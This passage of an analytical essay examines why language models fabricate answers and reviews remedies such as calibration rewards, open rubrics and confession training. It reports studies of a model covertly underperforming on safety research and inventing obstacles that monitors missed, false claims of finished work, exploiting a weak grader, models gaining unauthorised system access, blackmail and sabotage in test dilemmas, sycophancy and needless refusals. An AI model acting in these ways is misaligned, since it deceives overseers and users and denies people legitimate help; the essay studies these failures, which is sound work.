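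The first study, in 2004, had 618 participants, and the researchers offered a random group $1 per correct answer. The second, in 2008, had 1,511 participants. A third could earn $2 per correct answer, another third read an appeal saying that accurate answers would help the research, and the rest received neither. For half of the 2008 participants, the questions also mentioned President Bush, to make party loyalty more relevant.

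Both the payments and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Neither gave people new information about the economy, so some people must have had better information than their usual answers reflected, or could have made a less biased guess. This is hard to explain if all the partisan answers were sincere false memories.

Prior and colleagues allow for three ways a wish could influence an answer. Some people may knowingly give a false answer to support their side. Others may stop searching their memory once they find something that flatters their party. Still others may guess from partisan assumptions, as when a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate reasons that it must be high because a Republican is president. Searching memory selectively is close to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, while knowingly giving a false answer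 is more like cheering for a team. The payments can't separate these explanations because they could reduce all three kinds of bias.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people for saying "don't know" as well as for correct answers. These small payments sharply reduced the partisan gap and showed that people often recognise that they don't know the answer. Someone who has no idea of the unemployment rate may normally guess in their party's favour, but will admit ignorance if paid to. In such cases, the false answer results from both ignorance and party loyalty, much as brain damage and wishes may together produce confabulation in patients.

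The partisan experiments therefore offer a better test for motivated reasoning than the memory experiments. In the Haifa experiments, students could avoid mistakes by staying silent, so fewer errors could mean more caution. Prior and colleagues' participants had no "don't know" option, yet their answers still became less partisan. The equivalent test for a model would require it to answer every question, reward accuracy, and measure whether its remaining errors became less convenient.

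### Telling a model the marking rule

Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment like the Haifa one on models. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models from 2025. The prompt contained only the question in one condition and also explained how the answer would be scored in the others. The questions are about details such as the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president, so no wrong answer seems more convenient than another.

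The prompts stated the rule as partial credit for declining, which creates the same incentive as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The table shows the results on a scale where a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing. The score is therefore the share of questions a model gets right when there is no penalty, and the share right minus the share wrong when the penalty is one point.

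| Model | No penalty, rule hidden | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule hidden | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the prompt didn't mention the one-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 got 49% of questions right and scored 0.05, so it must have got about 44% wrong. Its score rose to 0.18 when the prompt stated the penalty. The other three models also did better when the prompt stated it, although Gemini 3 Pro improved only slightly. The models received no further training between conditions, so the difference came from the prompt.

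Claude Opus 4.5 also changed its behavior when the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty. When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the model got 37% of questions right, and its scores imply that it got about 30% wrong and declined about 33%. When the prompt told it to guess, it got 46% right. It had evidently been withholding some correct answers, as the Haifa students did.

GPT-5-mini declined most questions when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues found that when the prompt said only correct answers would earn credit and told the model to guess if unsure, it declined just 1.5%. Its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its share of right answers rose by only about six percentage points. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, far less often than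 on those it had chosen to answer.

The same instruction made almost no difference to o4-mini, which got 76.8% wrong without it and 79.3% wrong with it. By default, o4-mini already behaved as though it were taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes. GPT-5-mini didn't, but a sentence in the prompt made it do so. This supports the exam account of o4-mini's behaviour and shows that a model need not treat every question as an exam.

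When someone asks a model to guess, its answer isn't quite fabrication, because that person knows it may be a guess. The result matters because the model can produce a plausible answer to almost any of these questions, and whether it does depends partly on the instructions, not just on the information it has.

### Following the rule but misjudging the odds

The models responded much less well to larger penalties. In nearly every case, they declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

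A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right if the penalty is 3 points, or fewer than 90% if it is 9 points.

A student who wanted marks and could judge the odds accurately would not have scored below zero on average, but the Haifa students fell slightly short of that standard too. With the tenfold penalty, those who wrote their own answers were right 88% of the time, and they needed 91% to break even. So losing points under a harsh penalty does not prove that a model answers out of blind habit.

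The models may have applied the rule but overestimated their chances of being right. Suppose a model assigns each of a set of answers an 80% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. It will give those answers when the threshold is 75%, and lose points. That would resemble the students' mistakes about Sydney, because the error would be in assessing the answer. Alternatively, the model might correctly estimate an answer's chance at 60% and give it anyway, which would look more like a habit of answering.

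Kalai and colleagues had the models attempt each question twice and replaced an answer with "I don't know" if the model judged its two attempts to be inconsistent. With the one-point penalty stated, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and the other three models' scores by between 0.03 and 0.09. The second attempt therefore provided some evidence of uncertainty that the models had not used in their first answers. They could have avoided some of their errors without learning any new facts, although this doesn't show why they made them.

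Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure could help show why a model fabricates. An experimenter would first make the model answer every question and state its confidence, then let it skip questions under different penalties for wrong answers. Each penalty would set a confidence threshold below which the model should skip the question. If the model answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold, but that confidence was too high, it would be misjudging its accuracy. If it often answered when its stated confidence was below the threshold, it would be answering out of habit despite the penalty.

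Neither result would show that the model wanted points, because training could have taught it to respond to stated penalties. The experiment rules out a completely fixed habit of answering in the models that changed their behaviour, but it offers little support for motivated reasoning, because the penalties made answering less attractive without making any particular answer more attractive.

### Rewards during training

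A prompt can change a model's behaviour for one conversation, but training can change it even when nobody mentions a score. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training the assistant to satisfy customers made it far more likely to claim that a product had a feature when it had no information about that feature.

Training for correct answers can also make models less likely to decline to answer, even though the training doesn't reward pleasing a customer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked information needed to solve them. For example, such a problem might give a train's speed and departure time and ask when it arrives, but omit the distance. In some cases, standard reinforcement learning reduced the rate at which models declined these problems by more than 80%.

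When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable, the models largely recovered their tendency to decline such problems, with little loss of accuracy on those they could solve. This helps explain the original drop. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for identifying one that doesn't. It can learn to always answer without learning to favor any particular answer.

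This kind of training could easily produce fabricated details. To give an arrival time, a model has to assume a distance, and it may present that assumption as part of the problem. The assumed distance is convenient only because the calculation requires some number. This resembles the false step in Claude's cosine calculation, except that here no user has suggested the result.

Reward is part of the cause in these experiments, since changing the training changed the behaviour. But a trained habit of answering is enough to explain the results.

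### Switching on reasoning

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) compares a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with its chain-of-thought reasoning switched on and off, using 200 responses to trivia questions. With reasoning off, the model declined 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right, and confabulated (the study's term) on 66%.

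Whether reasoning improves the model's score depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, turning reasoning on raises the score from 3 to 17 points per 100 questions. If each wrong answer loses a point, and every response that was neither right nor a refusal counts as wrong, the score falls from −25 (3 − 28) to −66 (17 − 83).

The small model's training weakens the study as evidence about the effects of reward. DeepSeek trained it to imitate the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning. The small model could have copied a habit of answering without receiving the rewards that produced it. It had also learned to reason before answering, so switching reasoning off may have put it in an unfamiliar situation, and some of its refusals may reflect that rather than good judgment about what it knew.

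The comparison shows that the same model can decline to answer most of the time or never, with no change to what it has stored. Reasoning might help it find an answer, but it might also produce enough plausible text to make a guess look well supported. The study doesn't separate these effects, but a follow-up could let the model reason and then ask, before it answers, whether it has found any real evidence for its answer.

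*The Character of Confabulation* borrows Kopelman's terms, using "spontaneous" for confident, elaborate fabrications and "provoked" for briefer wrong answers. Of the responses with reasoning on, it classifies 29% as spontaneous confabulation and 37% as provoked. It sorts the responses by how predictable the model's words are, how much the model elaborates, and how far its stated confidence departs from a measure of its actual confidence. The categories agreed reasonably well with human labels on 50 examples, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

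That makes the categories useful for describing the responses, but they don't correspond well to Kopelman's patients. All of the model's false answers were responses to questions, so they were all provoked in Kopelman's sense. The woman who packed a suitcase to go and feed her little boy confabulated without being asked a question. A long, confident answer to a trivia question is a different behaviour, and its length doesn't suggest that it has the same cause.

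### Missing images and unfinished work

Trivia questions rarely give a model a reason to prefer one wrong answer over another. Questions about its inputs or its own work are better tests for such a preference, because it is often more convenient to say that an image arrived or a task succeeded than to say it didn't.

OpenAI tested how its models respond when a question refers to an image missing from the prompt. An older model, o3, answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time. GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, according to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay credited to Claude and published by Hetzscholdt.

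GPT-5 must have improved by getting better at noticing that the image was missing, becoming more willing to say so, or both. Storing more facts wouldn't have helped, because a model can't use them to work out what a missing image showed. Hetzscholdt presents the result as progress in training models to abstain. That seems plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

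Filling in a missing image has something in common with memory error. A model that has seen many questions about charts can produce the kind of value a chart usually shows, much as people add a cake to their memory of a party. It also treats something it made up as something it observed, which resembles a failure of reality monitoring. But the person was at the party and their memory of it has faded, whereas the model never received an image and its prompt is still available.

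A high rate of answering doesn't show that a model has a motive either. It shows a bias toward giving an answer, but not toward a particular one. A researcher could test for a more specific bias by asking about a missing sales chart and varying what the user hopes it shows. If one user hopes sales rose and another hopes they fell, a model that is only filling in a typical chart should give both users similar answers. If it invents a rise for the first and a fall for the second, a bias toward pleasing the user would be a better explanation.

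False reports of finished work lean more clearly toward a convenient result. Hetzscholdt reports an external test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had completed an impossible coding task. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new game strategy had won in tests the model never ran.

Rewards could easily encourage such claims. If a grader reads only the final report and favors reports of success, a model can get a good score by claiming success without doing the work. If the grader runs the code, the false claim earns no points and may lower the score. Training with these two graders should therefore produce different rates of false claims, even if the model gets the same practice at coding. If the claims were memory errors, we would not expect that difference unless the second grader also taught the model to check its records more carefully.

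An innocent mistake is also less likely on an impossible task than on an ordinary one. Someone who regularly finishes similar jobs might misremember finishing this one, but a careful look would show that they couldn't have. Still, a model may report completing a task simply because reports on coding tasks usually end that way. The evidence lacks a comparison with a task where reporting failure is more convenient.

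### Invented obstacles

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, describes something close to this comparison. It found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An invented obstacle supports the conclusion that the work can't be done, which is the opposite of falsely claiming that it is finished.

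OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, completed almost the same share under both descriptions. Because the tasks were matched, a lack of coding ability can't explain Astra's lower rate on the safety tasks.

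The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved activities such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. GPT-6 Astra instead continued to appear cooperative while doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

These invented obstacles come closer to having a motive behind them than any other fabrication discussed so far. Poor memory doesn't predict that a model will invent problems when a task is described one way and not another, and neither does indifference to truth, unless the false statement serves some other purpose the model has. An aversion to the research would explain both the reduced effort and the excuses.

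Even so, an excuse is not necessarily motivated reasoning. A person who dislikes a task may persuade themselves that it is impossible, which would fit Kunda's account, or may know that it is possible and lie, which would be deception. The difference in completed work can't show which of these GPT-6 Astra resembles. It also measures how much work the model did, not how often it invented an obstacle, so the evidence about fabrication itself comes from the cases that staff observed.

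The gap between the two kinds of task grew during reinforcement learning, even though completing fewer graded items would normally earn a lower score. If the model had been optimizing only for the score on each task, it should have done its best whatever the task was for. Training may have strengthened a broader tendency, such as acting on ethical doubts, that reduced its performance on particular tasks. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

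Rewards can teach a model to answer when it should decline, and they can make false claims of success more likely. But a tendency that grows during training may later produce fabrications that earn no reward or even incur a penalty, so "fabrication follows reward" is too simple as a general rule. Researchers therefore need to look at which false statement a model makes, what purpose it could serve, and how training scored similar statements.

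### Fewer invented references, more flattery

If one underlying tendency caused most fabrication and sycophancy, we would expect the two to rise and fall together. A Stanford study, described in Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), suggests that they don't always do so. Owen Queen and a colleague retested 50 well-known model behaviours reported between late 2022 and late 2025 by giving the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

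Almost half of the 50 behaviours had practically disappeared from newer models, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent papers. But three behaviours had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with users.

Developers may have trained newer models on published examples of older models' mistakes. Strong models once miscounted the "r"s in "strawberry", but the question is now so famous that a correct answer is weak evidence of counting ability in general. Invented references are also notorious, so models may do better on the original prompts than on new ones. Such training can't fully explain the contrast, though, because the prompts that reveal sycophancy had also been published.

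Both trends could still follow from rewards. Users can often check a reference in a few seconds, and a fake one embarrasses the company that made the model. Agreement is harder to recognise as a mistake, and many users enjoy it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised all their ideas, including harmful ones. Gubailovsky recounts that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate approval or disapproval in training. Such ratings can reward flattery while other parts of training discourage fake references.

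The memory account explains the fall in invented references about as well. A newer model may store more real titles, or be better at distinguishing stored titles from plausible inventions. Neither improvement would reduce its tendency to agree with users. On this view, invented references and sycophancy diverged because invented references depend mostly on the model's knowledge, while sycophancy depends mostly on what people reward.

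Invented references nearly disappeared while sycophancy grew, which counts against a broad version of Gao and colleagues' idea that fabrication is one form of over-compliance. If over-compliance were the main cause of both, they should not have moved in opposite directions. The shared tendency might still exist if better knowledge or a greater readiness to decline now keeps it from producing fake references.

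Fabrication and sycophancy can therefore vary independently to some extent, but probably not completely. Most users care little which author a fake paper is attributed to, so a model can stop inventing papers without becoming less agreeable. But in Liang and colleagues' shop, the invented fact was what the customer wanted to hear.

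## What each comparison implies for honesty training

Each comparison suggests a different way to make models fabricate less. If fabrication resembles memory error, a model needs better access to facts and a better ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge. If a model guesses because guessing scores well, developers should change the scoring. If a false answer is convenient, they should remove whatever makes it so, or reward the model separately for admitting what it did. Researchers have tried all of these remedies, but a remedy's success is only weak evidence for the comparison behind it, because a remedy can work without correcting the cause.

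### Supplying the facts

People with poor memories look things up. The equivalent for a model is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of relying on its weights. Kalai and colleagues list retrieval as one effective way to reduce fabrication. But when a search finds nothing, the model still has to choose between guessing and declining to answer.

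A search can also find only part of what the model needs. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) created this situation with HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and rewarded it only for correct answers.

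The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is what we'd expect if it reported 100% confidence nearly every time. The model had learned to use the documents but not to report when they were inadequate.

### Teaching a model the limits of its knowledge

Post-training can accidentally teach a model to fabricate. Suppose a developer trains a model on an answer that gives a minor poet's birthplace, which the developer knows but the model hasn't learned. The model may learn the birthplace, or it may learn to name a town whenever someone asks where an unfamiliar poet was born.

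Two papers from 2024 support this concern. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned new facts slowly from example answers and, as they learned them, made more mistakes about things they had previously known. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Katie Kang and colleagues found that models answer unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in their training examples. If the answers in those examples were "I don't know", the models tended to say so too.

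More recent work at Anthropic points to the same conclusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught models about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. Some models learned the material from ordinary documents, and others from conversations in which an assistant answered questions. Every set of documents produced better results than the conversations on tests of recall and fabrication. The researchers suggest that the conversations taught the models the facts but may also have taught them that the assistant makes things up on this topic. They didn't test that explanation directly.

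Developers can also train a model directly to decline questions. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes taking passages from the pretraining data, having the model write questions about them, and collecting several answers to each question. Where the model kept giving informative but wrong answers, Meta trained it to decline. Comparing answers with the passage exposes mistakes that the model makes confidently, which a penalty is least likely to prevent.

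This stage may explain why Kazei could predict errors from a model's internal state better for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen. The Llama probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over simple guessing when Kazei applied it to a different set of questions, while the probes for small Qwen and Gemma models lost most of theirs. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training stage.

Refusal training also has to work on questions that developers never checked, which requires something inside the model that distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Otherwise the model may learn to rely on a surface feature, like Qwen3-1.7B, which declined only questions about recent events. *XSTest*, a test that *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes, shows a similar failure in safety training, where models refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous.

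### Rewarding accurate confidence

On the guessing account, the remedy is to change the rewards. The simplest scheme gives a point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a fixed penalty for an error. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the TruthRL method sets the penalty at one point, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each size of penalty. Training separate models is expensive, and one fixed threshold doesn't suit both a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose. The paper's own method aims to give fine control over the confidence target.

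Damani and colleagues took a different approach. Their model answers every question but also states how confident it is, and its reward depends on both:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10% confidence.

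Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward for giving it is:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. An answer that is 30% likely to be right earns −0.4 on average if the model claims to be certain, and 0.09 if it says 30%. The highest average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

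The point for a correct answer is essential because, with only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other ways of grading confidence can still favor deliberately wrong answers, even with the extra point. Under a common logarithmic rule, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and confidence stated honestly, would score about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

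The table shows how the new reward performed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The other tests are six sets of questions on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **None** | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
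| **Reward for correctness only** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| **Reward for correctness and calibration** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would also have had almost no calibration error, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. AUC is a better test because it measures whether the model was more confident when it was right. The model trained with the new reward had an AUC of 69%, compared with 50% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

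But that second model had more information than its stated confidence showed. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUC of 72%. On HotpotQA, the new reward seems mainly to have taught the model to report uncertainty that ordinary training had left unreported, as the guessing account would predict. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence did much less, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

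The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects, where the calibration error was still 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers. If a model answers the same question with three different birthdays, each with 60% confidence, at least two of the dates are wrong, and the percentages can't all be right because they add up to 180%.

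A confidence score doesn't remove the false answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding doubtful answers may be better, particularly for people who ignore warnings. A developer can do this by setting a confidence threshold, but then has to decide how many correct answers to withhold as well.

### The cost of caution

In Kalai and colleagues' consistency check on SimpleQA, a model declines to answer if its two attempts disagree. This gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. The table shows the check's effect per 100 questions, calculated from their published scores.

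| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 10 | 19 |
| **GPT-5** | 7 | 30 |
| **Grok 4** | 13 | 32 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 3 | 10 |

The model would have answered correctly in between about a fifth and a third of the cases where the check made it refuse. The check is still worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and for GPT-5 if it does more than about a quarter as much.

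Training can push a model much further toward refusal. Developers often have a model attempt the same question several times, then reinforce the attempts that score best. If errors lose points, refusals score zero, and the model refuses every time, then no attempt scores better than the others. The model learns nothing from the question and may keep refusing it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about collapse in this type of training.

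Models that search for information have a stronger incentive to refuse, because refusing takes far less work than a series of searches. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls the result "lazy refusal" and lowers the reward for refusing questions that the model can probably answer. Roughly, refusing earns 0.2 points if the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly, and 0.9 if its chance is 10%. The reward for refusing also falls when the model refuses too many questions overall and rises when it refuses too few.

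*CalibraRL* (2026) likewise bases the reward for declining on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. It combines this with a reward for accurate confidence, in a system that retrieves documents, and reduced the average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three question sets. Both methods measure the model's ignorance question by question, whereas using a fixed penalty means assuming that the model can already judge what it doesn't know.

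Researchers who count only fabrications will miss unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs its tests, so that a model has to decline in one version of a task and act in the other.

### Changing the tests

Even a worthwhile trade of some correct answers for fewer errors lowers a model's score on a leaderboard that measures only accuracy, so Kalai and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks. They would keep the existing questions but add a sentence explaining the scoring, for example that a wrong answer loses a point and that the model should decline to answer if it is less than 50% likely to be right. They call this an "open rubric".

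They prefer stating the penalty for a wrong answer to creating more tests of fabrication, because such tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards. Stating the penalty also avoids an argument about how bad each error is. Inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and a model has no access to the standard that a hidden marking scheme applies.

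When the marking scheme was stated, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage companies to adopt such methods. However, the result at zero slightly overstates the check's benefit, because the check would have been pointless there and the researchers replaced it with a step that chose the better of the two answers. The results show that a developer can switch the caution off when a test doesn't reward it. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can stay cautious without losing marks.

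A larger worry is that a model could learn to follow open rubrics perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversations. Models already decline more often when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, but users rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without stated rules are closer to real use. They also note that marking every response as right, wrong or declined leaves no room for a useful hedge like "I would guess". Open rubrics would remove one reason to build models that bluff, but developers would still have to decide how a model should behave when a prompt gives no scoring rules.

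### Removing the motive

If a model fabricates because training rewards fabrication, developers can stop rewarding it, for example by running the code the model reports on or adding unanswerable problems to its training. The hard part is finding the cause, and OpenAI did not find it for the obstacles GPT-6 Astra invented.

The problem also extends beyond fabrication. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to "motivated reasoning". That label doesn't identify which part of the training to change.

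Another approach keeps the original reward and adds a separate one for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards a model for turning itself in while letting it keep what it gained.

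In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not followed the instruction.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all cases, so the model would have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations.

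A further experiment used a weak grader that the model could fool. As training went on, the model's answers increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes, yet its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI attributes this to honest reports usually being easier to write than coherent invented ones. The confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought. This is useful because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

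OpenAI found that nearly all the violations that confessions missed occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore work best against fabrications that a model can recognise as such, and worst against anything that resembles a sincere false memory. They aren't an ideal remedy for motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense either, because people who have persuaded themselves of a convenient conclusion don't think they have anything to confess. The fabrications that confessions suit best are more like a person knowingly cutting a corner.

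Even a correct confession may not show that the model knew about its error when it answered. The model that miscounted its words may have noticed the error only when the second prompt told it to check. Researchers could test this by giving the same answer to another copy of the model and asking it to write the report. If the copy found just as many violations, good proofreading would be enough to explain the confessions, without assuming that the first model had known about the violations. The reports would still help users who want to catch errors.

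OpenAI also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and that its experiments were small. A user who sees only the main answer gains nothing unless someone reads the confession and acts on it.

### Training with reasons

A model trained to decline or confess in particular situations might learn to do so only in those situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried to avoid this by teaching a model why it should act in a certain way. They studied harmful conduct rather than fabrication, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

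The model originally did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the reasoning seems to have made much of the difference.

The most efficient training data was less like the test, and consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations worked as well as 28 times as much text about assistants facing temptations themselves, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations like those in the test had improved the test results but did not improve the audit results as much. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. When the researchers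 skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit its constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

The equivalent for fabrication would be to train the model on explanations of why an invented reference harms the reader, as well as on examples of declining to provide one. Such training might also reduce invented test results, which harm people for much the same reason. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this. Explanations could make a model more willing to admit doubt, but it can't learn from them which of its memories are false.

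It is also unclear how often training carries over in this way. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on the same examples learned different values if they had first been trained on documents about different principles.

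These findings are compatible with Lindsey's warning. A method that reduces deception on one benchmark may also reduce it on another, yet have no effect on whether a coding agent claims to have run tests it never ran. A developer who has trained a model to admit ignorance about trivia therefore can't assume it will be honest about its own work without testing that separately.

### One invented reference

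Suppose a user asks for a study showing that free bus travel improves school attendance. The model names a real economist and a real journal, but the paper doesn't exist. How well each approach to honesty training works depends on why the model invented the paper.

If the model confused details from two real papers, a search should help, because it will find no match for the title and may turn up one of the real papers. But if nobody has ever done such a study, the search might return a study of bus travel and employment, which the model could cite for a claim about schools. The paper would be real, but the model would have made up what it found. This is more likely if training has rewarded the model for supporting whatever the user believes, because a search then gives it more material to select from.

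Now suppose the model is guessing, and registers only a 20% chance that the reference is real. If a real reference earns one point and a false one carries no penalty, giving it earns 0.2 points on average. With a one-point penalty for a false reference, the average falls to −0.6, so the model should decline. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the model would score highest by giving the reference and stating 20% confidence, which earns 0.04 on average, but a student in a hurry might copy the reference and leave out the percentage.

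The penalty works less well if the reference seems as familiar to the model as a real one. Suppose the model treats it as 90% likely to be real when the true figure is 20%. By the model's estimate, giving the reference gains 0.8 points on average, but it actually loses 0.6. Further training may teach the model that such references are usually false. But if nothing in the model distinguishes the real ones from the false ones, training can only make it less likely to give any of them. Out of 100 such references, it would withhold 80 false ones and 20 real ones that the user could have used.

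Perhaps instead the model invented the paper because graders preferred answers with references and never looked them up. The obvious remedy is to have graders check the references. A confession could also help if the model can detect that it never confirmed the paper's existence. If it can't, it will report that it provided a real study, as requested. That report would be honest in the sense that it matched the model's information, but it would give the user a second false assurance.

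Rewarding candour more strongly wouldn't solve this. Suppose 5 of every 100 references are false and the model can't tell which. If the grader knows the truth and rewards accurate reports of whether a reference is real, the model does best by always saying that it is. Its reports will be 95% accurate but will catch no fabrications. If 80 of every 100 are false, the model does best by always saying that its reference is false, and will wrongly reject 20 real papers. A grader that doesn't know the truth has to judge the evidence in the report, which the model could also invent, for example by making up an abstract. When the model can't tell which references are false, it needs a way to look them up before it reports on them.
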